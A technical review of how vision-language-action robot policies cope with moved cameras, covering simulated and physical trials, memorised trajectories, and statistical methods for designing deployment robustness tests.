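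Li and colleagues report that π0 trained on one camera view solved about 65.3% of rollouts from that view but only 6.3% after a 15-degree rotation. Training on 13 views prevented this collapse, but π0 then solved only 42.0% from the better of the 0- and 15-degree views. If these figures cover the same tasks, training on more views lowered the success rate near the original camera by more than 20 points. Their explanation is that a policy working in the robot's frame must map very different images to the same action. CamVLA reached 70.0% from the better of the same two views, which supports this explanation.

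Li and colleagues also spaced the training views further apart. The middle columns show success on unseen views in percent.

| Spacing of training views | π0 | CamVLA | CamVLA given the true camera pose | Error in estimated rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 33.2 | 51.4 | 52.3 | 1.4° |
| 30° | 25.5 | 34.0 | 40.0 | 4.8° |
| 45° | 16.8 | 21.2 | 26.3 | 8.3° |

Even with the true camera pose, the success rate halves as the spacing between training views widens, so converting directions correctly solves only part of the problem. Li and colleagues suggest that the visual features change too much in an unfamiliar view, which would make even the motion in the camera's frame wrong. Wider spacing also means fewer training views (13, 7 and 5), and fewer demonstrations if they kept 100 per view, so part of the decline may come from having less data.

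### A frame that follows the motion

*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a frame that depends on the motion instead of the camera. Its action head, MCF-Proto, predicts a rotation at each step, builds the motion in the rotated frame from a few shared components, and rotates the result back. The head could then use the same components, with different rotations, to pull two drawers that face different ways. Training uses no rotation labels and compares only the final motion with the demonstration.

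MCF-Proto solved 69.7% of the camera variants in LIBERO-Plus and 66.0% of the starting-pose variants. It beat the best published results that Yang and colleagues list by 15.7 points on starting poses but by only 3.3 on cameras, where π0-FAST had already reached 66.4%. They describe the gains in both categories as especially clear.

It isn't clear that the learned frame caused the camera gain. The experiment that tests the parts separately appears to cover only standard LIBERO, where an ordinary action head scored 93.8%, the frame alone 94.7%, the shared components alone 94.4% and the full design 97.7%. It also isn't obvious why the frame would help with camera changes. The network still predicts the rotation from the same image features, and if the training camera never moves, nothing in training links the rotation to the camera's position.

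The learned frame seems to reflect the demonstrated motion, but only when combined with the shared components. Yang and colleagues measured the angle between that motion and the nearest of the frame's three axes. It was about 33 to 36 degrees with the frame alone and 11 to 19 degrees with the full design. Three randomly oriented perpendicular axes would give about 32 degrees on average, so the frame alone did no better than chance.

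### A new objective without new cameras

The fixes so far change the data or the form of the action. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed only the training objective of two world-action models, ImageWAM and FastWAM, and kept the data and policy architecture. Instead of generating future images, the policy learned to predict how a frozen network encodes images from slightly later in the demonstration. They discard the component that makes this prediction after training. The table gives success rates in percent on LIBERO-Plus.

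| Policy | Camera | Starting pose |
|---|---|---|
| ImageWAM | 57.9 | 54.8 |
| ImageWAM with the new objective | 83.8 | 49.2 |
| FastWAM | 24.2 | 50.3 |
| FastWAM with the new objective | 25.4 | 68.0 |

These results come from a fixed sample of 1,506 variants, of which roughly 240 should be camera variants. ImageWAM's 26-point camera gain and FastWAM's 18-point pose gain are too large to be due to chance, but the other two differences could be.

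ImageWAM's new score of 83.8% is higher than any earlier camera result in this report for a policy trained only on the standard demonstrations. Training with one camera therefore does not always make a policy dependent on the nominal camera, at least when the policy also has a wrist view. Predicting the future seems to help, because ImageWAM solved 80.0% of all sampled variants when it predicted the encoding of a later image and 69.7% when it predicted the encoding of the current image.

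But nearly the same change did not improve FastWAM's camera score. The two models use different backbones, and Yu and colleagues chose the network that supplies the encodings separately for each model, partly based on these scores. It isn't clear which difference matters. The results give another reason to treat cameras and starting poses as separate problems, since each model improved on only one.

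### How far a lack of variety explains the failure

With a fixed camera, the network can learn to link pixels directly to motions, a shortcut that becomes unreliable when the camera varies. The 58-point gain in Huang and colleagues' comparison and the decline in Li and colleagues' results with fewer training views are both consistent with this explanation.

Varied data seems to give less protection when it comes earlier in training. Fei and colleagues credit varied data for the robustness of π0 and π0-FAST, yet π0 solved only 13.8% of the camera variants in their tests. π0.5 had also trained on large and varied robot data before fine-tuning, but it scored 16.8% after Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on one camera without a wrist view. Either the earlier training had not taught it to handle new views, or fine-tuning undid what it had learned. Testing the policy with the camera moved at several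 points during fine-tuning would help show which.

### Generalisation or a wider training set

Most of these experiments test camera views similar to those used in training. Fei and colleagues' training views were 5 degrees from the test views, Li and colleagues' main test used views between familiar ones, and Zhang, Duan and colleagues drew training and test views from one pool. Huang and colleagues drew their moved cameras from the same range of positions as the test. High scores show that a policy can handle new views within the range it was trained on, which is useful if an operator knows roughly where the camera might end up, but they are weak evidence about positions outside that range.

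Huang and colleagues directly tested whether a policy could handle new viewpoints by training it on only part of the viewpoint range. For camera distance, horizontal rotation around the scene and turns in place, they held out one band inside the training range and another beyond its edge. In both training runs, the consistency term improved success beyond the edge for all three kinds of change, most of all for horizontal rotation. This is the best evidence here that a training method can extend a policy to new viewpoints.

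The consistency term did not help with changes in camera height. After training on pairs with the camera raised by 8 degrees, the policy with the term did worse at 15 degrees than the one without it. The narrower range of training cameras also lowered success with the nominal camera in both runs.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the term adds little where the training pairs already cover a viewpoint. But in their main experiment the pairs covered the whole test range, and the term still added 7.4 points. Perhaps the narrower range was easier to learn, which would leave less room for improvement.

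Even a lookup policy can do well with a moved camera, so these tests don't show whether a retrained policy still reaches for memorised places. Swapping objects would be a good way to check this in Fei and colleagues' retrained OpenVLA-OFT. If it still closed its gripper at the old place, as the original did, camera dependence and memorised destinations would be separate faults, and a developer could fix the first without fixing the second.

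## Tests on physical robots

Three of the groups whose fixes appear in the previous section also tested them on physical robots with a moved camera, and a fourth group did the same with a smaller policy. These trials supply most of the hardware evidence on viewpoint shifts, but each group tested its own method and chose the baselines, tasks and camera positions itself.

Physical trials are slow, because someone has to reset the scene after every rollout, so the counts are often small. A Wilson interval shows how little a small count can establish. For a success rate p over n rollouts, its 95% limits are

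[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Five successes in ten rollouts give a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 76% for the success rate, while 50 in 100 give 40% to 60%. These intervals assume that rollouts are independent and do not account for how a policy would perform on other tasks, so the true uncertainty is usually larger.

### Rotating the camera by 5 to 15 degrees

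Li and colleagues tested CamVLA, which estimates the camera's pose itself, in the most finely graded trials. A Franka Research 3 arm did five household tasks, such as standing a basket upright and wiping a table. The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations of each task from each of five camera positions, then rotated three of those cameras around the robot's base. No policy had a wrist camera. Each percentage in the table comes from 300 rollouts.

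| Policy | Training position | Rotated 5° | Rotated 10° | Rotated 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 39.3 | 16.0 |
| π0 with CamVLA | 79.0 | 68.0 | 55.3 | 29.3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 64.7 | 52.0 | 35.7 | 14.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA | 80.7 | 72.3 | 53.0 | 33.0 |

The intervals here are fairly narrow, at 58% to 69% for π0's 63.3% success rate and 12% to 21% for its 16.0%. The two ordinary policies' success rates fall by 10 and 13 percentage points after a 5-degree rotation and by about three quarters after a 15-degree rotation, even though both policies had trained on five views. GR00T N1.7 stood the basket upright in 57 of 60 rollouts from the training positions and in none of 60 after a 15-degree rotation.

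Even these small angles matter because the camera turned around the robot's base, not the gripper. After a 5-degree rotation, an object 50 cm from the base appears where an object 2 × 50 cm × sin 2.5° ≈ 4.4 cm away would have appeared before. After 15 degrees, the displacement is 13 cm. A policy that reads table positions from the image and the gripper's position from proprioception would miss by that much. The arm also had few chances to correct itself, since it executed 20 actions at ten per second and so moved for two seconds before the policy used a new image. In Li and colleagues' simulations, the policy used a new image after a quarter of a second.

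CamVLA beats the ordinary policies by 13 to 20 points at every angle tested, including zero. It loses about as many points as they do by 15 degrees, so its advantage seems to come more from being a better policy overall than from tolerating camera movement. Li and colleagues call its performance at 15 degrees robust, but it fails about two thirds of the time at that angle. They tested no larger rotations because both the baseline and CamVLA did poorly beyond that point.

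The pose estimates were also much worse on hardware than in simulation, where the estimated rotation was off by 1.4 degrees. On the physical robot, the error was 2.5 degrees at the training positions, 4.7 after a 5-degree rotation and 9.4 after a 15-degree rotation. The 4.7-degree error is about what the network would get by outputting the camera's original pose, so pose estimation probably explains little of CamVLA's lead at 5 degrees.

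### A new camera near the old one

Policies are usually fine-tuned on a single fixed camera on LIBERO, and Zhang, Duan and colleagues tested this setup on hardware. They fine-tuned several policies on ten demonstrations of each of 15 tasks, all filmed by one third-person camera, and ran each policy ten times per task on a Franka Panda arm. They repeated the test with another camera mounted near the first. The table gives successes out of 150, with the Wilson interval in brackets.

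| Policy | Training camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95 (55–71%) | 63 (34–50%) |
| π0 | 76 (43–59%) | 52 (28–43%) |
| Their model, actions in the robot's frame | 87 (50–66%) | 62 (34–49%) |
| Their model, actions in the camera's frame (Observation-Centric VLA) | 102 (60–75%) | 81 (46–62%) |

OpenVLA-OFT had the largest drop, 21 points, but kept about two thirds of its success rate, and the other policies kept more. This loss is much milder than OpenVLA-OFT's collapse in LIBERO-Plus without a wrist camera. A small camera shift could explain the difference, since Zhang, Duan and colleagues say only that the new camera was near the old one and give no distance or angle.

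The fairest comparison is between the two versions of the paper's own model, which differ in the frame of the predicted actions. The camera-frame version succeeded in 15 more rollouts with the old camera and 19 more with the new one. The evidence that it also handles the camera change better is the difference between those margins, which is four rollouts out of 150. The trial also used the new camera's measured pose, as the method requires, so it doesn't test what happens when a camera is bumped and nobody notices.

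In another test, on eight tasks, they varied the camera's position slightly while recording the demonstrations and recalibrated the camera before testing. They conclude that the camera's frame helps more when the training views vary. The lead of the camera's frame grew from 9 to 10 rollouts out of 80.

Results for single tasks are too uncertain to interpret. OpenVLA-OFT baked the bread in six of ten rollouts with the old camera and one of ten with the new one, but the confidence intervals for these success rates overlap (31% to 83% and 2% to 40%). On pouring water, it succeeded five times with each camera.

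### Positions outside the training set

Huang and colleagues used a RealMan RM-75 arm to test whether their consistency term helps at camera positions the policy never trained on. Three synchronised cameras filmed 70 demonstrations of each of three tasks: putting a battery in a box, closing a laptop lid and taking headphones off a stand. They then tested the policies from the three training positions and from three new ones: one farther away, one between two training cameras, and one higher and angled down more steeply. They describe these shifts in words and pictures but do not give the angles in degrees.

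Both policies were versions of π0.5 trained on all three views with the wrist camera masked, but only one had the consistency term. The table gives successes out of 30 per task, with Wilson intervals for the new positions.

| Task | Without the term: training positions | Without the term: new positions | With the term: training positions | With the term: new positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery box | 25 | 17 (39–73%) | 26 | 23 (59–88%) |
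| Headphone stand | 25 | 5 (7–34%) | 24 | 14 (30–64%) |
| Laptop lid | 30 | 26 (70–95%) | 29 | 30 (89–100%) |
| All, out of 90 | 80 | 48 (43–63%) | 79 | 67 (65–82%) |

The overall gain at new positions, from 48 to 67 successes, is unlikely to be due to chance. The intervals for the headphone task are about 27 and 34 points wide and overlap slightly, but a direct test of the difference gives p ≈ 0.01. For the laptop lid, 30 successes out of 30 is compatible with a true success rate of 89%, and the policy without the term succeeded almost as often.

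The effect of moving the camera depends on the task. A laptop lid is large, and its hinge guides the motion once the gripper touches it. The headphone band is thin, and Huang and colleagues found that most failures came from poor alignment just before contact. The new views hid the band or made its depth hard to judge, and the policy had no other image to use.

Huang and colleagues also report that the gain grows as the new position gets more extreme, from 4 more successes in 30 rollouts at the farther position to 6 at the rotated one and 9 at the higher one. The gap between 4 and 9 is about one standard error, so this trend may be chance. They call the headphone task at the higher position their most informative case, with no successes in ten rollouts against four in ten. The confidence intervals for these success rates are 0% to 28% and 17% to 69%, and an exact test of the difference gives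 p ≈ 0.09.

The trial did not include a policy trained on a single camera, so it measures how well training on three views transfers to other views, but not how much moving the camera worsens an ordinary policy's performance.

### A camera in someone's hand

A hand-held camera is a harder test because the view keeps changing while the arm moves. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, ran this test on a small policy that isn't a VLA, since it has no vision-language model. They moved the cameras after every ten demonstrations and also trained the image encoder on pictures of motionless scenes from many angles, which are easier to collect than demonstrations.

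The physical robot succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts (65%, with an interval from 43% to 82%) when a person moved the camera during the task. It succeeded in 73% when the camera was still but in an unfamiliar place. Since 73% of 20 is not a whole number, this figure may be an average over several tests. A difference of 8 points is far too small to detect with 20 rollouts.

The paper reports an average success rate of 43% with moving cameras, but this combines the physical robot with four other tasks, apparently all simulated, that scored 55%, 55%, 20% and 20%. In simulation, the software chose a new camera angle at every step, which is harsher than moving the camera by hand but produces no motion blur. The hardware result is therefore better than the average suggests, but much less certain. Yang, Finn and Sadigh tested no other policy with a hand-held camera, so it isn't clear how much their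 training method contributed.

Their trials with still cameras did compare their method with ordinary training, using the same extra data from DROID for both. When the camera positions were changed, the Franka arm put a pen in a cup in 20% of rollouts with ordinary training and 60% with their method. If each figure comes from 20 rollouts, as in their other physical tests, the confidence intervals are 8% to 42% and 39% to 78%.

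Li and colleagues show CamVLA working with a hand-held camera in a series of images, but report no success rate for it.

### Evaluations across many laboratories

Larger evaluations avoid some of these problems, because the people running the robots aren't testing their own fix. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared seven generalist policies at seven universities. An evaluator sets up any scene and task, runs two policies one after the other without knowing which they are, and records how far each got and which was better. Evaluators made 612 such comparisons, then ran the other five policies on the same tasks, for 4,284 rollouts in all. Three of the study's authors also helped develop π0-FAST, a version of which came out strongest, so the study isn't entirely independent, though the blinding makes favouritism difficult.

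RoboArena's robots stand on mobile tables, so scenes and camera viewpoints change from one test to the next. A good score therefore implies some tolerance of camera placement. But the objects, lighting and task change too, so the effect of the camera can't be separated from theirs. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes it hard to vary the camera angle alone, and recommend smaller targeted tests for this. Both policies in a comparison also use the same camera view, so a view that harmed them equally would leave the ranking unchanged.

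In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to four kinds of robot, with 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites such as homes, offices and factories. The five VLAs and three general-purpose AI agents they evaluated all struggled to complete tasks reliably. They note that differences between set-ups, including camera placement, make it hard to attribute a result to the policy. Their standard set-ups for the three robot arms all include wrist cameras, which could hide some of the drop in performance caused by moving a third-person camera.

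RoboColosseum also has a track in which each VLA trains on 100 demonstrations per task. The team records these at the test site, with the same robot and surroundings, to match the test conditions. This is a sensible way to measure how well a policy learns a task, but it has the same main limitation as LIBERO, because the camera and scene stay close to those in the demonstrations. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents another large evaluation on real robots.

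### Whether simulated scores predict real ones

None of these studies ran the same policies through the same camera shifts in simulation and on hardware, so they provide no correlation between simulated and real performance losses. The correlations that Atreya and colleagues report are between different evaluations on physical robots. Rankings from their blinded comparisons matched a reference ranking better than rankings from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. Some of that agreement is expected because the 4,284 rollouts used for the reference ranking include the 1,224 from the comparisons.

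The three fixes allow a rougher check, since their developers tested each one both in simulation and on physical robots. The table shows percentage success rates with unfamiliar cameras before and after adding each fix. The hardware figures for CamVLA are averages over the three rotations.

| Fix | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in the camera's frame | 45.2 → 53.2 | 41.3 → 54.0 |
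| CamVLA on π0 | 33.2 → 51.4 | 36.2 → 50.9 |
| CamVLA on GR00T N1.7 | 28.4 → 38.4 | 34.1 → 52.8 |
| Consistency term | 79.8 → 87.2 | 53.3 → 74.4 |

In all four pairs, the training method that did better in simulation also did better on the physical robot. But researchers seldom publish a fix that worked in simulation and failed on their robot, so these pairs are biased towards agreement. The sizes of the gains matched less closely. The gain on hardware was nearly twice the gain in simulation for GR00T N1.7 and nearly three times for the consistency term. The tasks and shifts differ between the columns, so the success rates aren't comparable.

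Differences between robots also limit what any single simulated score could predict. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, after fine-tuning, GR00T N1.7 performed best on one robot and π0.5 on two others. They measured agreement between the policy rankings on four robots with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all rankings are identical, and found 0.24. Unrelated rankings would average 0.25, so a policy's rank on one robot was no guide to its rank on another. With so few policies, the true agreement could be higher, but a ranking from LIBERO's simulated Franka arm may still not hold for a different robot.

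### What hardware has and hasn't confirmed

Trials on physical robots confirm that slightly rotating the third-person camera can sharply lower the success rate of policies without a wrist camera. They also confirm that changing how a policy is trained or how it represents actions raises success at new camera positions, though each method's benefit has been confirmed only once, by its own developers.

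These trials leave several other findings from simulation untested. A wrist camera protected policies in LIBERO-Plus, but Li and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both left that camera out. Many physical robots have a wrist camera, so the losses in these trials may overstate what an operator would see. The near-total failure of policies trained on one camera is also unconfirmed, because the only hardware trial of such policies found moderate losses after a camera shift of unknown size. No group repeated LIBERO-MAX's experiment, in which the camera jumps once partway through the task.

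Trajectory memorisation has the weakest support from tests on physical robots. The simulated tests swapped or removed objects to see where the gripper would close, but none of the camera trials on physical robots did this.

The trials rule out blind replay for policies that failed when only the camera moved, such as GR00T N1.7. Scene-triggered replay is still possible, since an unfamiliar view could cause the policy to select the wrong stored motion. The reported failures are often near misses, such as a grasp slightly to one side of the object, which is consistent with a policy that misjudges position. But a memorised reach could also narrowly miss if the objects were close to their positions in the demonstrations.

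The closest evidence of memorisation on a physical robot is still a single rollout by Kim and colleagues, in which RDT-1B poured ingredients where the bowl should have been. RoboArena's data may already contain better evidence, because its evaluators upload the images and actions from every comparison. Researchers could search those recordings for arms that reach towards places where there is no object.

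## Designing a test of deployment robustness

Published benchmarks can't measure how often a robot will fail at the site where it will be installed, because their designers chose the cameras, scenes and disturbances without that site in mind. But the findings so far suggest how to build a test that can.

### Stating the range

A success rate means little without the range of conditions in which the robot will work, so the first step is to write down how far each camera may move or turn, where objects may stand, and which lighting and instructions to expect. A robot in a fixed cell might need to tolerate a camera turn of 5 degrees, while one on a mobile table needs to tolerate a much wider range.

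Some rollouts should use settings drawn at random from the range, and others should use settings at its edges. Suppose a camera may turn by up to 10 degrees either way, and the policy always succeeds up to 8 degrees and always fails beyond that. Uniform random draws would give a success rate of 80% without showing where the limit lies, but a few rollouts at 10 degrees would reveal the problem. One or two settings per disturbance are too few. In LIBERO-MAX, Zhang and colleagues found that HiMem-WAM's success differed by 36.4 points between two ways of moving an object's destination.

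Noting which conditions the demonstrations already cover also helps. Jiang and colleagues object that LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO use inputs outside the training data, so a drop in performance on them may only show weak generalisation. They instead changed SimplerEnv's stacking task, for example by asking for the yellow block on the green one instead of the reverse. These variants appear in the training data about as often as the official conditions. A policy that fails on one of them has not learned something it was shown, and demonstrations of new conditions may not fix that.

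The test should give the policy the same cameras it will have in use. Huang and colleagues, who masked the wrist camera, warn that their success rates aren't comparable with standard LIBERO-Plus results. Masking suits a study of causes, but an operator needs the result with every camera working. The operator should also test the policy with the wrist camera knocked out of position, which LIBERO-Plus never does.

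### Cases where the trained motion must fail

Camera tests can't detect memorised destinations, so the procedure also needs cases in which every demonstrated motion would fail. The simplest case puts the target outside the area the demonstrations cover. A gap inside that area is not enough, because even a lookup policy can interpolate across it. Testing several distances is better than testing one, since π0.5 reached every object that had moved less than 20 cm but few that had moved more than 30 cm.

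In some of the cases where the target object has been moved, its old place should be empty, and in others another object should stand there. A further set of cases should keep the scene unchanged but name a different object in the instruction. In every case, the tester should record where the gripper first closes and confirm that the task is possible, for instance by manually steering the arm through it.

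Physical trials by Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, show why gripper positions are worth recording. They fine-tuned π0.5 on simulated demonstrations and tested it on moving a physical arm's gripper to the rim of a bowl. When the bowl stood next to a plate, the gripper often went to an empty area up and to the right of the bowl. The policy may have memorised a destination, which would be the hardware evidence that the camera trials lacked. Because it had learned the task only in simulation, a constant mismatch between the simulated and real cameras could also explain the error. Moving the bowl a long way would help to distinguish these explanations, because a memorised destination would stay where it was, while a constant error would roughly follow the bowl.

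### Two baselines

Testers should run a lookup policy and a small trained network on the same cases as the policy under test. The lookup policy of Grachev and colleagues solved 82.4% of their LIBERO-Plus variants, so a VLA's score of 80% there would prove little. The small network gets only a task number, so its score shows whether a condition requires any understanding of language.

The lookup policy can also be used to check the test. It should fail in the cases designed to make the trained motion fail. If it succeeds in one, the target probably hasn't been moved far enough.

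On a physical robot, it would take many rollouts to find out which image features make a good lookup policy. Grachev and colleagues propose an offline measure, Local Action Consistency (LAC), that needs only demonstrations. For a frame held out of the memory, let D_near be the mean squared distance between its action chunk and those of its eight nearest frames, and D_task the same distance to all stored frames from its task. Then

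LAC = 1 − D_near / D_task.

An LAC value of 1 means that similar-looking frames precede identical actions, and 0 means that they are no more informative than other frames from the task. LAC had a correlation of 0.78 with the lookup policy's success across the features compared, but it didn't reliably rank features of similar quality. It can therefore rule out poor features, but choosing among good ones still requires a few rollouts.

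### Pairs and separate results

Each changed rollout needs an unchanged partner with the same task and starting state, as in LIBERO-MAX. Nobody can restore a physical scene exactly, but marks on the table bring it close. Changed and unchanged rollouts should also alternate, so that a gradual change in daylight affects both equally. Zhao and colleagues alternated between the two policies they were comparing for a similar reason.

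For the analysis, Zhang and colleagues use an exact McNemar test, which considers only the pairs whose two outcomes differ. If the change had no effect, each of those pairs would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. Suppose that 50 pairs include nine losses and one gain, a net loss of 16 points. The chance of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, is

2 × (10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 2.1%,

so even 50 pairs can reveal a loss of this size. Some cases should also run several times with nothing changed, to show how much the outcome varies by luck. Ma and colleagues point out that LIBERO-Plus, with one rollout per variant, can't measure this.

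Separate results for each condition matter more than the total, because the total depends on how many variants of each kind the benchmark contains, and no workplace will have the same mix. Ma and colleagues' version of ABot-M0 solved 80.0% of LIBERO-Plus overall, but it solved 94.9% of the lighting variants and only 60.8% of those with a new starting pose.

Reporting conditions separately requires more rollouts. Zhang and colleagues offer a reduced version of LIBERO-MAX with 800 pairs, a tenth of the full set. Its overall success rates and net losses stayed within 2.4 points of the full results for all 14 policies, but the team keeps the full set for detailed comparisons of single conditions.

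### From separate rates to expected success

Separate rates let an operator calculate the success rate to expect at a given site. If the camera is displaced in a share q of runs, and the policy succeeds at rate s₀ with the camera in place and s₁ with it displaced, overall success is

S = (1 − q)s₀ + qs₁.

Fei and colleagues report that OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera scores 95.3% under nominal conditions and 16.8% with the camera moved. If the camera is displaced in a tenth of runs,

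S = 0.9 × 95.3% + 0.1 × 16.8% ≈ 87.5%.

The failure rate rises from 4.7% to about 12.5%. Runs with a displaced camera make up a tenth of all runs but account for two thirds of the failures.

The 16.8% is probably too pessimistic for a slightly knocked camera, because it includes very large shifts. An operator would need s₁ for the shifts that are likely at the site. The value of q is also a guess unless someone records how often cameras move. With more than two conditions, the formula becomes a sum over all of them. Combinations, such as a moved camera and a new background, need their own terms because their effects don't simply add.

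An average also doesn't show when the failures happen. A displaced camera usually stays displaced until someone notices, so in 1,000 runs, the 100 with a displaced camera might be consecutive, and about 83 of them would fail.

### How many rollouts are enough

A run of successes proves less than it seems to. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

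p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 50 rollouts without a failure, this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%. A policy that fails one time in 18 could therefore pass such a test by luck. (*REIN* (2026) uses the same formula for the answers of language models and gives 4.57% for 64 attempts.) To bring the limit below 1%, n must be at least

ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

or 299 rollouts, all successful. A single failure raises the number to 473. If each rollout takes five minutes including the reset, 299 rollouts take 25 hours for one condition.

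When some rollouts fail, the exact Clopper–Pearson method gives the corresponding limit. Two failures in 50 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 12.1%. *CORE-RL* (2026), on certifying policies learned by trial and error, warns that approximate intervals can be much too narrow when the failure rate is close to zero. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the exact one-sided limit as a safe default for success-or-failure outcomes.

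These limits hold only if the rollouts are independent and come from the same range of conditions as later use. Suppose a tester runs ten rollouts at each of 30 camera positions and sees no failures. If the position alone determines the outcome, there are only 30 independent results, and the limit is 9.5% instead of 1%. It's better to draw a new position for every rollout and measure repeatability separately. If developers retrain the policy after a failure, the count has to start again with new cases, because they may have fitted the policy to the old ones.

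Simulation might reduce the number of physical rollouts. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) addresses how to get valid confidence intervals for real success rates from a few physical trials and many simulated ones. A natural approach is to run some scenes both in simulation and on the physical robot, then correct the simulated average by the average difference. This saves work only if the simulator predicts which physical rollouts will fail, and the camera trials on physical robots didn't establish that it does.

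### Random, chosen and worst-case disturbances

Testing with disturbances drawn at random from the stated range gives an estimate of how often the policy will fail in use. Deliberately chosen disturbances, such as swapped objects, help to explain why it fails. In worst-case testing, software searches for the conditions that degrade the policy's performance most. This can uncover failures that random draws would miss, but the resulting failure rate does not predict the rate in use.

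*Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) compared random and worst-case disturbances on LIBERO. Each disturbance rotated objects, changed the lighting or placed an ordinary picture on the table, but none moved the camera. To find the worst cases, a search tried ten settings in each round and then concentrated on those that most changed the policy's actions or made the task fail. The table gives failure rates in percent, first for random settings and then for the search.

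| Policy | Undisturbed | Objects rotated | Lighting | Picture on the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5 | 56.0 / 83.0 | 38.0 / 63.0 | 33.0 / 71.0 |
| UniVLA | 7.3 | 49.5 / 88.0 | 12.5 / 34.5 | 14.3 / 63.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 42.0 / 68.0 | 26.0 / 48.0 | 21.0 / 56.0 |
| π0.5 | 4.0 | 35.0 / 86.0 | 5.0 / 12.0 | 12.0 / 46.0 |

Policies can rank differently in random and worst-case tests. π0.5 fails less often than OpenVLA-OFT when objects are rotated at random, but more often under the worst rotations the search found.

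Those worst cases seem to occupy a small part of the possible settings. When Liu and colleagues spread the settings ten times more widely around the ones the search had found, π0.5's failure rate on LIBERO-Spatial under rotation fell from 98% to 18%, the same as for random rotation. Such cases would seldom arise by accident, although a person trying to make the robot fail might produce one. Some rotations may also make the task impossible for any policy, because objects could take any orientation and an arm can't put something into an upside-down bowl. Training on the worst cases lowered π0.5's failure rate under the search from 85.8% to 56.8%, and impossible cases may account for some of the remaining failures.

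Zhao and colleagues exclude impossible cases by keeping only scenes in which the policy sometimes succeeds. Their method, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers that describe a LIBERO-Spatial scene, six of them for the camera's position and orientation. It corrects any scene that no longer fits the instruction and runs the policy four times in each scene. The search favours scenes that cause many failures, but also scenes that produce different activity inside the network, so that it doesn't keep finding the same weakness. π0.5 succeeded in 98.4% of rollouts in the usual scenes and 38.0% in a held-out sample of the scenes Q-DEG found.

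The way scenes are selected affects how to interpret such rates. Zhao and colleagues also kept scenes from plain random sampling if the policy had both succeeded and failed in the four rollouts. The policy had therefore solved at most 75% of the rollouts in any of these scenes, yet π0.5 solved 77.4% when it retried a held-out sample of them. Many of the scenes had evidently been kept because of one unlucky rollout, so a tester should repeat any failure that a search finds before acting on it.

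A set of worst cases also goes out of date when the policy changes. After training on its own successes in Q-DEG's scenes, π0.5 solved 81.8% of the held-out scenes, up from 38.0%. Versions trained on scenes from three other methods also improved, to between 62% and 72%. Varied training scenes may have helped all of them, but the test scenes also targeted the original policy's weaknesses, which a changed policy may not share. Only a new search against the retrained policy would show how bad its worst cases are.

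A search also needs a sensible range of scenes. When Zhao and colleagues sampled evenly from every scene their simulator allowed, 3,200 rollouts produced no scene in which π0-FAST succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. The policies failed consistently in these scenes, so the test couldn't show where π0-FAST's limits were.

Other methods can help choose what to test. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) aims to rank factors such as lighting and object locations by how much they will reduce success, without any physical rollouts under the changed conditions. An operator could then use physical rollouts to test the highest-ranked factors. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searches for small changes in an object's shape that cause policies for grasping, inserting or opening things to fail. This matters when a robot will handle many versions of the same product.

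### Fixing the camera in place

For a robot that stays in one cell, bolting the camera down and checking its position regularly is probably cheaper than developing a policy that tolerates any view.

Suppose someone knocks the camera once in every 500 runs, and a technician checks it every 100 runs. Each knock then goes unnoticed for an average of about 50 runs, so the camera is displaced in a tenth of all runs, as in the first calculation. Checking every ten runs would cut this to about 1% and raise overall success from 87.5% to 94.5%. To get the same result without more checks, the policy's success with a displaced camera would have to rise from 16.8% to about 87%. Huang and colleagues reached that level in simulation, but needed hundreds of thousands of extra training images. Software could check the camera before every run by comparing the position of a fixed mark in the image with its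 recorded position.

However, the check must detect small shifts. In CamVLA's physical trials, a rotation of only 5 degrees lowered ordinary policies' scores by 10 to 13 points. The policy has to work under any shift the check lets through, so the tester should include those shifts in the test.

A fixed camera mount does not address the other weaknesses. A policy that reaches for a memorised place will still do so when the object has moved. In *Where Success Breaks* (2026), changes in lighting and background shifted the robot's approach enough to make it miss grasps, and left a plug just off a socket that required an accuracy of under 3 mm. *RobustVLA* (2025) reports large failures from small errors in motor calibration, irregular signals and delays in the motors, none of which a camera check would detect.

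A camera mount also does not help a robot that moves between sites, or one whose broken camera is replaced with one that has a different lens. For a robot in a fixed cell, the main effect of a mount is that most of the rollouts that would have tested moved cameras can test moved objects and changed instructions instead.
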